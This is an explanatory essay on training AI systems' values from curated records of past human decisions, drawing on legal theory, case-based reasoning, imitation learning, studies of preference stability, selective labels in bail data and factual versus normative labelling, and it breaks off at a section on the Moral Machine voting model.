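# Learning an AI system's values from curated records of past human decisions

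## What it means to learn values from recorded decisions

One way to teach an AI system values is to have it learn from cases that people have already decided. The cases may come from court rulings, content moderators' logs, committee files or collections of everyday moral judgments. The attraction is mostly practical, because people can often decide a case well without being able to write down the rule they followed. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) likewise notes that an expert may know how to demonstrate a task to a robot without knowing how to program it.

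The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that helps people and companies settle disputes outside the courts, has built a system on such cases. In November 2025, the association and its international division, together known as AAA-ICDR, opened an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who argue on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). They trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, which are arbitrators' written decisions, and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs. In early 2026, the association still offered the service only for this type of dispute but expected to widen it later that year (AAA, 2026).

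Suppose a machine learns from 1,500 arbitration awards, many of them concerning builders who did extra work on spoken instructions and want payment. The machine might learn to predict who wins. It might also learn how much proof of the instruction arbitrators require before they order the client to pay, a standard that may not be written in any contract or rulebook. That standard is much closer to what people mean by a value than the ability to predict winners is, but it is also harder to check whether the machine has learned it correctly.

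### One hundred late fees

A hypothetical committee has ruled on 100 requests to waive a late fee. Its file is a *record*, a stored collection of cases and the decisions people made in them. Each request is a *case*, meaning the facts of a situation and, usually, the decision. The outcome on file, "grant" or "deny", is the *decision label*. The committee is the *decider*, the person or body that made the recorded decision. *Curation* is the work of choosing which deciders, cases and labels enter the record, and which entries to correct or remove.

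The meaning of "case" varies a little. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) collect questions that people might ask an AI system, and they call the question alone a case. An entry in their repository is complete only when it also includes a judgment about which responses would be appropriate.

Suppose the committee's file records whether each applicant was in financial hardship and whether they had paid late before.

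| Facts of the request (invented data) | Cases | Granted | Denied | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship, no earlier lateness | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Earlier lateness only | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| All requests | 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |

The last column is already close to a *policy*, which in machine learning means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward function*, by contrast, is a numerical score for outcomes or actions that represents what an agent is trying to achieve. The committee has no such score on file, so a learner would have to infer one from the rulings. A *norm* is a standard about what should be done, and a learner may pick it up from decisions even though nobody wrote it down. "People in hardship deserve some leniency" would be a norm of this committee if its members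 believe it, which the grant rates make likely but don't prove.

The main methods learn different things from the same 100 rulings. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, copies the grant rates, so an applicant in hardship who has never paid late gets the waiver about nine times in ten. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the rulings. Here, that function gives hardship a positive weight and earlier lateness a negative weight of about the same size, because applicants with both get the waiver exactly as often as applicants with neither. A developer who wants something people can read and argue about might extract a principle, such as "waive the fee for people in hardship who have not paid late before". Or the developer can keep the rulings whole as *precedents*, past cases that guide or bind later decisions, and treat each new applicant like the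 earlier applicant in the most similar situation.

The principle is one of four rules that summarize the table equally well. Applied without exception, each agrees with 74 of the 100 rulings. The other three are "waive the fee for anyone in hardship", "waive it for anyone who has not paid late before", and "waive it unless the applicant has paid late before and is not in hardship". No fixed rule based only on hardship and past late payment can do better, because the committee split evenly on the 40 requests where the four rules disagree.

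Judges face the same problem when earlier cases support several rules equally well. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which compares precedent in law with training data in AI, Caputo (2026) writes that judges then choose the best rule by appealing to considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle. A machine in the same position would have to get those considerations from somewhere other than the 100 rulings.

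It could also put off the choice. LessWrong's reference page *Value Learning* describes a proposal that Daniel Dewey made in 2011. Dewey's agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions, which score outcomes and are closely related to reward functions. It assigns each candidate a probability based on what it has observed, then acts on the probability-weighted average. An agent that began by giving the four rules equal probability would still do so after seeing the fee record, since all four fit it equally well. That doesn't decide any of the 40 hard requests, but it makes the uncertainty visible, so a person could do something about it.

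Recorded decisions differ from another common kind of training data, in which people compare options they are shown. A rater might see two draft replies to a late payer and say which is better. That answer ranks the two drafts, but it doesn't show whether either was fit to send or whether the office should have waived the fee at all. An advantage of comparisons is that the rater sees both alternatives, whereas a recorded ruling may include little about the options the decider rejected. But if raters ranked all 100 applicants from most to least deserving, the ranking alone wouldn't show how many should receive waivers, while the committee's rulings, though inconsistent, provide some evidence about that.

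### Predicting a decision and knowing what to decide

Suppose a model forecasts that an applicant with both hardship and earlier lateness has a 50 percent chance of a waiver. The forecast predicts this committee's decisions about as well as the two recorded facts allow, but it doesn't help a clerk who has to grant or deny the request. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) raises the same problem with a less even split, asking whether knowing that 70 percent of annotators think an action is right and 30 percent think it is wrong tells us anything about how a machine should act.

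The difficulty remains even when a large majority agrees. The same work cites a 2018 finding that most annotators thought it better for a self-driving car to run over business executives than homeless people, and overweight people than athletes. A person can report that majority view accurately and still not want a car to act on it.

This criticism was aimed at Delphi, an AI system trained on a large collection of people's judgments to give moral verdicts on briefly described actions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, defends it as an exercise in *descriptive* ethics, the study of what people believe. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, while "abandoning babies is bad" is *prescriptive*, a claim about how one should behave. Some of the confusion between the two comes from the word "normative", which philosophers use to mean prescriptive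 and social scientists often use for whatever most people do. People are also more likely to say that one should avoid an action if they believe most others avoid it, so a record of moral judgments may partly be a record of what the deciders thought was usual.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects the defence, arguing that a model that gives moral judgments inevitably creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intended. It adds that someone describing a population's morals expects conflicting judgments and can simply report them, but someone who has to say what is right can't give two judgments that conflict.

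The objection seems correct for any system that people use to make decisions, though it has less force against a model that only social scientists consult. If the office lets a model trained on the 100 rulings handle next year's requests, the old grant rates will determine how the office treats people, rather than just describe what the committee did. Those rates reflect the four refusals in the group of 40 whose other members got waivers. The committee may have known something about those four applicants that was not in the file, or it may have been careless. A model that only predicts rulings has no basis for treating these two possibilities differently.

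It helps to separate the questions, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does for dilemmas in which an observer must decide whether to report somebody. It asks each language model whether reporting is right, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. For the late fees, the questions would be whether the office should waive this one, whether the committee would have waived it, and what the machine will now do. The 100 rulings are direct evidence only of what the committee would have done. Answering the other two questions requires a further assumption, for instance that the committee was usually right.

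### Where the idea comes from

Moral reasoning from particular cases, traditionally called casuistry, is far older than computing. Historians trace it to Aristotle and put its peak between about 1550 and 1650, when Jesuit priests relied on it in hearing confessions. Casuists examined the circumstances of each case and were wary of applying an ethical theory strictly. In his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57, Blaise Pascal accused such priests of using the method to let wealthy donors off lightly, and the word has had a bad reputation ever since. Applied ethicists returned to the method in the later twentieth century, partly because it can handle conflicts between rules. Pascal's worry about the people who handled the cases applies equally to whoever curates a record of decisions for an AI system.

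Common law courts, such as those of England and the United States, give past decisions a weight that people rarely give their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, someone who doubts her own earlier decision normally just thinks again, while a court may have to follow an earlier ruling that it believes was wrong. The entry distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has *theoretical* authority when the circumstances in which it was made, such as who the judges were and how much evidence and time they had, give good reason to think it correct. It has *practical* authority when it partly constitutes the law, so that later courts must take it into account even if it was a mistake. If the late-fee rulings are only evidence of the right answer, the four odd refusals may be errors that a learner should disregard. If the rulings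 bind, a later decision has to follow those refusals or point to a relevant difference.

AI researchers took up the idea in the early 1980s under the name *case-based reasoning*, which means solving a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and on how one situation reminds people of another. They consider CYRUS the first case-based reasoning system. Janet Kolodner developed it at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, which included legal scholars, produced an early legal system called HYPO. It used precedents to build and assess arguments for both parties to a dispute, without trying to reach a single answer.

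Aamodt and Plaza give an example that resembles the fee committee's work. A financial consultant with a difficult credit decision remembers a company that was in similar trouble, and on that basis recommends refusing the loan. Aamodt and Plaza also stress that a case-based system keeps each newly solved problem for later use, so its stock of cases grows.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that when engineers specify all of a robot's responses by hand, it can react meaningfully only to inputs they anticipated. One way around this limit is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to act as the people in the record acted. An early and famous success was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project in which a neural network learned to turn images into driving actions. The network was tiny by today's standards, with a single hidden layer of five units, but it drove a vehicle across North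 America. Osa and colleagues divide later methods into those that replicate the behaviour directly and those that try to recover the hidden objectives behind it.

Both groups of methods learn from demonstrations, which typically pair situations with the expert's actions and leave out the reward, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes. The data therefore record what the driver did at each bend, but not what the driver was trying to achieve. Osa and colleagues also list questions that anyone who builds such a system must answer, two of which apply to learning from a committee as well as to training a robot arm: whom to imitate when several experts are available, and what to imitate, given that recordings of experts also contain movements that were never part of the task.

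## Whether past decisions are evidence of what people value

A recording of a skilled driver includes movements that have nothing to do with driving, and a committee's file may include rulings that have little to do with what its members value. Anyone who wants to teach a machine values from such a file has to explain why the rulings are evidence of values at all. Legal scholars have supplied most of the pieces of an answer, which together make roughly this argument:

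- Premise 1: People made the decisions under real constraints, and the decisions had real consequences.
- Premise 2: The decisions settle conflicts that abstract principles leave open.
- Premise 3: Some of the decisions, above all in law, come from procedures with a claim to legitimacy.
- Premise 4: Decisions with these features mostly reflect the values of the people who made them, or of the people on whose behalf they made them.
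- Conclusion: A record of such decisions is evidence of what people value, and an AI system can learn from it.

The fourth premise usually goes unstated. The conclusion doesn't follow without it, and most of the objections turn out to be objections to it.

### Why rulings might beat surveys and principles

The appeal to real consequences is partly a criticism of surveys, where respondents face no consequences for careless answers. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay regards surveys of moral judgment as lacking authority and becoming outdated almost immediately. Legislators, by contrast, risk their jobs when they misjudge the public. Nay, who founded the company Norm Ai, therefore treats law as "a knowledge base of societal values" that a machine can read. For example, a ban on phone calls while driving shows that legislators think the practice seriously risks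 a crash. A rule about which side of the road to use reveals much less, because it only coordinates drivers.

Judges also have to give an answer, as Boeglin (2026) points out in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. Philosophers can debate indefinitely whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but a court hearing that case must eventually rule. Boeglin argues for a "law-first" approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human aims and values. Developers would use legal rules, theories and methods of interpretation both as models for an AI system to learn from and as limits on what it may do.

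Rulings also fill gaps that general principles leave. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly excludes cars, but *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) lists harder cases, such as a baby stroller, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, and a military truck that someone wants to mount as a memorial. Each ruling on such a case narrows what the rule can mean, and later disputes start from that narrower meaning. Principles written for AI systems have the same gaps. If a developer tells a model to be fair, the model has to apply whatever meaning of the word it learned from the training text. Caputo argues that a set of rulings would make the model more predictable, because the developer has chosen the examples that define the word.

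Legitimacy is a separate consideration, because a legitimate decision can still be wrong. In a democracy, people can vote out legislators, comment on proposed regulations and sit on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, contrast this with the private companies that write most of the rules for AI systems. But some records have a much stronger claim to legitimacy than others. Boeglin thinks the claim is strongest for statutes and extends only "to a certain extent" to judge-made law, so it is weaker for a record of court rulings. It is weaker still for a content moderation log, since a company wrote the rules and hired the moderators. Arbitrators have authority because two parties agreed to give it to them, which is no reason for anybody else to accept their standards.

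Boeglin adds that law should be easier for a machine to learn than ethics, because it has many worked examples and lawyers agree more about what is legal than people do about what is right. In support, Boeglin cites a report that US appeal courts affirm more than 90 percent of district court decisions. That is shaky evidence of agreement, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions, which inflates the figure. However, appealed cases are probably also more doubtful than most, which lowers it.

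### What a later judge takes from a precedent

Even if the record is good, legal theorists disagree about what a later judge should take from it. Caputo compares two of them because AI developers face the same choice.

Under Ronald Dworkin's theory, *interpretivism*, a judge decides a new case in two stages. She first lists the theories that could decide the case and checks them for "fit", rejecting any that clash with most of the important precedents or that state no principle of justice. She then picks the remaining theory that gives the legal record the best moral justification. Cass Sunstein thinks lawyers do, and should, stay closer to the facts, by looking for earlier cases that resemble the new one and settling on a narrow principle that explains the resemblance. People who disagree about justice in general can often agree that a particular ruling was right, which Sunstein calls an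 *incompletely theorized agreement*.

In the late-fee file, four rules fit the 100 rulings equally well, so a follower of Dworkin would ask which of them makes the committee's practice look most just, and might choose the one that helps anybody in hardship. A follower of Sunstein would go back to the 40 evenly split requests and look for something else the granted ones had in common, such as a recent illness.

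Caputo compares Dworkin's test of fit to pretraining, in which a language model learns patterns from a mass of text, and the "best light" test to the later training that steers the model towards written principles. The comparison is flawed in an important way, because Dworkin's judge rejects from the start any theory that lacks a principle of justice, while a model in pretraining learns whatever patterns the text contains, including prejudices.

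Neither theorist relies on the rulings alone. Dworkin's judge also brings a sense of justice to them. Sunstein gives priority to settled judgments about particular cases, but concedes that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so analogy needs a standard of relevance from elsewhere. The US Supreme Court's reasoning went wrong in *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which it upheld forced sterilization. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used an analogy, but Sunstein blames the ruling on a sweeping principle, the public welfare, which Holmes never tested against all the relevant precedents. A follower of Dworkin could answer, about as plausibly, that Holmes needed a better principle.

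### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The same problem arises for a machine that learns from rulings, because no number of facts about what the committee refused entails that it should have done so.

The best reply is that evidence for a conclusion doesn't have to entail it. A ruling, unlike a driver's hand movement, is already somebody's verdict on what should happen. If the deciders are right more often than not, their verdicts make some answers more likely than others. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain kind of request deserves a waiver, and a panel judges such questions correctly 80 percent of the time. One grant by the panel raises that probability to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Grants by three equally accurate panels that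 judged independently raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

But to measure the 80 percent, somebody would have to know the right answer in at least some cases without consulting the panel. So the reply still assumes that the panel was usually right, which is itself a moral judgment. This assumes much less than a complete ethical theory would, and people can argue about it sensibly by asking what the panel knew and whether it had a stake in the outcome.

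Boeglin suggests a way around the problem. People often behave badly, so watching them can't establish what is ethical, but watching judges may establish what is legal. This relies on Holmes's definition of law as a prophecy of what courts will in fact do, which Boeglin acknowledges is controversial. It also requires a separate argument that an AI system ought to follow the law. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI, and this more modest claim seems easier to defend.

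### What else goes into a decision

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the assumption that choices reveal what people value. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*. AI researchers often infer them with a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Applied to the committee's 36 grants and 4 refusals in cases of hardship without earlier lateness, the model would imply that members clearly preferred granting and that the refusals were random errors.

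More rulings would average out the slips if they were random, but people's errors follow patterns. For example, the wording of a question affects the answer, and an initial number sways later estimates. Suppose the members grow stricter once they have granted several waivers in a month. The model doesn't account for that habit, so it would attribute some of the strictness to the committee's values, however many rulings it had.

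Limited options also make past decisions a less accurate record of what people value. If a committee can only grant or refuse a request, its decisions won't show that members would have preferred to let people pay in instalments. Decisions can also reflect power as well as values. Nay concedes that law reflects how a society has come to distribute political power, and cites a study by Neal Devins and Allison Orr Larsen of US appeal court cases that the full court reheard. The study found little sign of partisan behaviour from the 1960s through 2017, then a sharp rise between 2018 and 2020.

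Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, some of which they may be unable to put on a single scale, and that utility theory offers no test of which preferences are acceptable. This part of the critique helps the case for records of official decisions. They conclude that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. They also criticize developers for confusing judgments under a specific norm with people's preferences all things considered. A ruling is usually a judgment under a specific norm. For example, a committee member who would personally abolish late fees may still refuse a waiver because the policy requires it.

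So rulings are better evidence about the norms of a role than about the personal values of whoever fills it, and developers of many AI systems need the norms of the role. The critique applies more strongly to systems that learn from purchases and clicks. It is also stronger when a record keeps only the decision labels, because nobody can tell whether a refusal came from the policy, from habit or from an empty budget. Written reasons help, though decision-makers sometimes write them afterwards to justify an outcome they already wanted, as Sunstein thinks Holmes did.

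### Gaps and old injustices

Law mostly sets out what people must not do. Nay concedes this and is unsure how far an AI system could learn from public law which goals to pursue. Boeglin finds some positive guidance in public spending, since a society that pays for childhood education presumably values it. But Boeglin's examples also include subsidies for local sports teams, which may only reflect successful lobbying. The better reply is that AI systems will nearly always act on behalf of someone who supplies the goals, so law only has to limit how they pursue them. Boeglin accepts that the objection would be strong against AI systems that acted independently. Where the law gives no guidance, a system could look for the purposes behind the rules, fall back on an ethical theory or leave the choice to a person. The objection also applies more to law than to records of decisions in general, since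 a research funder's files are full of judgments about what is worth doing.

Records of past decisions reflect the injustices of their time. Boeglin proposes reforming the law for everyone, and doubts that AI systems should follow different rules from people. That answer is fair for the law in force but poor for training data, because repealing a statute doesn't remove the rulings made under it from existing datasets. Nay argues that law has an advantage over ethical theories because legislatures keep revising it, which would keep an AI system up to date with society. This works only if the system consults current law or its developers retrain it. Nay also wants research on how to weight legal data to allow for historical injustice, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the record alone can't justify them.

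Kolt and colleagues accept that an aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about, say, a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to challenge it, because a system that picks which laws to obey could erode the rule of law. They suggest international human rights law as one outside standard.

The record may also contain nothing about the situations an advanced AI system will face. Legislators wrote most laws for people and expected only partial enforcement. Conduct that is harmless in one person may do damage when billions of AI agents engage in it at machine speed. Kolt and colleagues reply that law has already coped with multinational corporations and government bureaucracies, though they describe their predictions about human-level and superhuman AI as hopeful. Courts often extend old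 law to new situations by analogy. Sunstein's concession matters here because the less a new case resembles the old ones, the more the outcome depends on someone's judgment of which resemblances count.

### Evidence or authority

A developer can treat past decisions as evidence to weigh or as authority to follow. The decisions deserve serious weight as evidence because they had consequences and settled hard conflicts, but a good track record doesn't oblige anyone to obey them. A decision could bind people who think it mistaken only if it is legitimate, it still stands, and the body that made it governs them. For example, an AI system in a hospital would have to treat a binding court ruling on patient consent as authority, but would treat the 1985 minutes of the hospital's ethics committee as evidence. Even Boeglin doesn't ask for perfect obedience. Boeglin suggests, in terms borrowed from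 the legal scholar Henry Prakken, that AI systems could be "rule-guided" but not "rule-governed", concentrating on serious risks of breaking laws that carry real penalties and that authorities regularly enforce.

The choice between treating past decisions as evidence and treating them as authority matters most when people now think a decision was wrong. As evidence, *Buck v. Bell* shows what most of the justices were willing to accept in 1927, when eugenics was respectable. A learner can give it almost no weight or keep it as an example of a mistake. As authority, the ruling remains binding whatever anyone thinks of its reasoning. A lower court can distinguish a case by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts, but the Supreme Court is the only court that can overrule the decision, and it has never expressly done so.

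The Supreme Court does overrule some precedents. Sunstein listed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, among the fixed points of American law, but Caputo notes that it did not remain one. When the Court overturned it in 2022, the majority called adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". People tolerate some wrong precedents because following precedent makes the legal system more stable and predictable, a benefit that doesn't depend on whether the precedents are correct.

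Following precedent also makes later rulings worse evidence, because judges who follow a decision may not agree with it. Suppose again that a panel is right 80 percent of the time, and that three panels in a row grant the same kind of request. If they judged independently, the odds that granting is right are 64 to 1. If the second and third panels granted it only because the first had, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as after the first ruling alone, and any mistake the first panel made appears in the record three times.

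## How a record is compiled and which errors enter it

Someone who helps compile a record may know that one panel merely copied another, which a later reader can't tell from the rulings. That person also chooses the deciders and cases, sets the question the deciders answer, decides how to combine answers that disagree, and corrects or removes entries. When a developer takes over an old record, other people will have made most of these choices years earlier, for reasons unrelated to training a machine. The choices are easier to see when someone builds a record from scratch.

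Feng and colleagues did this for AI systems that people ask for legal advice. They began with 33 seed cases, many of them questions posted to a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American players sells user data, runs ads, and asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In August 2023, 20 legal experts from the US and the UK discussed the cases in six online workshops. They considered five types of reply: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. A reply counted as appropriate if the expert would have no concerns about a member of the public reading it. The workshops mainly produced a list of *dimensions*, facts that affect which reply is appropriate. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play, and whether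 its advertisers also collect data.

GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, then writes variants of a seed case, changing one dimension at a time. When asked for three variants of the advertisers' data collection, it wrote one in which the advertisers collect nothing, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. Paid members of the public correct variants that make no sense. They also rate each type of reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. The judgments therefore come from people, and GPT-4 supplies only the facts of each case. Feng and colleagues describe this procedure without reporting any ratings, so their work doesn't yet show how good the resulting record would be.

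The division of labour seems sensible, but a lot depends on which considerations the experts raise in the workshops. Suppose the public thinks a fuller answer is appropriate when the person asking can't afford a lawyer. If none of the experts raised that point, GPT-4 probably wouldn't vary it between cases, and the ratings could then show that it matters only if a member of the public happened to write it into a case.

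### Deciders who change their minds

Most records contain one answer per decider per case, which is enough only if the decider would give the same answer next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with choices about who should get a kidney. In the larger of its two studies, participants compared pairs of invented patients who differed in traits such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of elderly dependents. Each participant answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats less noticeable. Of the 82 people recruited, 52 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

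Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of repeats on which a person gave their more common answer. It was at least 99 percent on three easy pairs, where nearly everybody chose the same patient, and between 86 and 88 percent on three pairs that divided the participants. The lower scores show less stability than they seem to, because the score can't go below 50 percent and somebody who flipped a coin every time would average about 59 percent over twenty repeats. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

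Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the three divisive pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. They also changed their answers more often when a model fitted to those answers gave the two patients similar scores. But these close calls are also the most informative entries in a record, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other. Feng and colleagues suggest that ambiguous cases, and cases on which people take no firm stance, may make weak precedents. Leaving them out would keep many unstable answers out of the record, but a machine would then have to guess where the switch happens.

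Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on about 80 percent of pairs, surprisingly little more than the roughly 73 percent for models of different people. The comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, and a model trained on only one session is noisier. For a simulated decider who always followed the same rule, predictions from models of different sessions matched on only 89 percent of pairs.

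The participants were mostly Americans with nothing at stake, and a real transplant committee may well be more consistent. But a committee's file rarely contains the same case twice, so a curator can't tell from it how consistent the members were. A curator who can still reach the members could ask them to decide a sample of old cases again without seeing their earlier answers. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions like this when the matter is serious and the questions are hard.

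### Cases whose outcome nobody saw

Past decisions also affect which outcomes can be recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. The "labels" in the title are these outcomes, not the judges' decisions, which are recorded for everyone. Many other screening decisions leave the same gap. A lender, for instance, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The missing outcomes may do little harm if a machine only has to copy the rulings, but they matter a great deal to a curator who wants to find and remove bad ones.

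*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants in the sample analysed, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

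A curator might delete every release that led to a missed court date, hoping to leave only good decisions. Out of 1,000 defendants in that riskiest group, this would remove 273 of the 485 releases and none of the 515 detentions, lowering the release rate in the file from 48.5 percent to about 29 percent. Some of the 515 would presumably have come to court if released, but the file doesn't show which ones. A machine trained on the cleaned file would learn a harsher norm than the judges followed.

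Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If judges jailed people in order of risk, the stricter ones would jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release, whose outcomes are on record. The judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same differences between judges in a test called *contraction*. The test starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, has the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the results.

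Kleinberg and colleagues also estimate that their algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people. This claim is harder to support, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, and those estimates could be wrong if judges saw something important that the file omits. They report that the results stayed broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about these unrecorded facts.

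Another of their results suggests that the unrecorded facts didn't help the judges much. They trained a second model to predict the judges' own rulings, then simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. The simulated judge did much better than the real ones, so departures from the usual pattern seem to have been mostly noise. This gives some reason to suspect that the fee committee was careless in its four odd refusals, but not a strong one, because bail in New York depends on one prediction and a fee waiver may depend on several things. Not all judicial errors are random, however. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when they predict defendants' misconduct.

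Where deciders cannot be compared in this way, researchers sometimes ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does so for neurological patients whose treatment prevented doctors from observing whether they would have recovered. It evaluates models against experts' guesses for those patients, and separately for patients whose outcomes are certain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead proposes to fill in outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. That is reasonable if they agree because of their expertise, but judges who all jail the same kind of defendant may share a prejudice.

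Sometimes the decision itself is missing from the record. Parties who settle leave no ruling, and a fee office might file every refusal, in case of an appeal, but only half its waivers. A true waiver rate of 50 percent would then appear as 33 percent. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) analyses learners who see some decisions more often than others, and constructs a rule that corrects for this selection before they imitate anyone. A curator of the fee office's record could correct it by counting each recorded waiver twice, but would first have to find out how many waivers went unrecorded.

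### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Files often contain the facts of a case but no ruling. One way to fill the gap is to have people check the facts and let a computer apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that this produces stricter labels than asking people directly whether somebody broke the rule.

The researchers invented four codes, each with three forbidden features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. Some labellers saw only factual questions about the features, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a labeller reported any of the three. Other labellers read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, and nobody worked in more than one condition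 for the same code. The table shows how much higher the violation rate was, on average, when the labels came from factual answers rather than judgments.

| Invented code | An item breaks the code if it has any of these | Extra violations with factual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meal policy | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
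| Apartment rules for dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum guidelines | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The two methods gave significantly different labels for 3.5 percent of the forum comments and 37.8 percent of the meals. The figure rose to 63 percent for meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest. The methods should agree, because a violation depends only on the three features.

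To test whether the people who judged violations had just known more about the situation, Balagopalan and colleagues told another group of labellers the context, for instance that they were assessing clothes for an office or school, but still asked only about features. A gap remained for all four codes. Asking about the features before the violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the code rather than broke it. Balagopalan and colleagues favour the explanation that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgment. Ruling that a medium-sized dog can't live in the building could harm somebody, whereas only describing the dog as large would not.

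They then trained models on each kind of label and compared the models' predictions on new items with people's direct judgments. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and flagged more violations that people hadn't found. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the forum comments, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by about 2 percent, while training the smaller model on direct judgments instead of factual labels raised it by 5.5 percent. But the results on comments varied a good deal between training runs, so this comparison is less certain than the general pattern.

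The test treats direct judgments as correct, so the models trained on factual labels were bound to score worse wherever the two kinds of label differed. That is the right test for a machine that should decide as people do. An organization that considers its staff too indulgent might prefer the factual labels, but it would be changing the norm rather than recording it. The size of the gap may be particular to this study. The researchers recruited everyone through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. Ordinary comments or meals would include more clear cases and probably show a smaller gap.

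An advantage of learning from people's past rulings is that they are direct judgments. A curator who reconstructs missing rulings can lose this advantage. If the fee office has payment dates for 1,000 old requests but no rulings, a curator might ask clerks whether each applicant had ever paid late and mark every "yes" as a refusal. A clerk would have to say "yes" about an applicant who once paid a day late, but might still have granted the waiver.

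### Many deciders, one label

When people disagree about a case, a curator often has to turn their answers into one label. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) postponed this step in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* by first building a model of each person. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18.25 million choices on the site.

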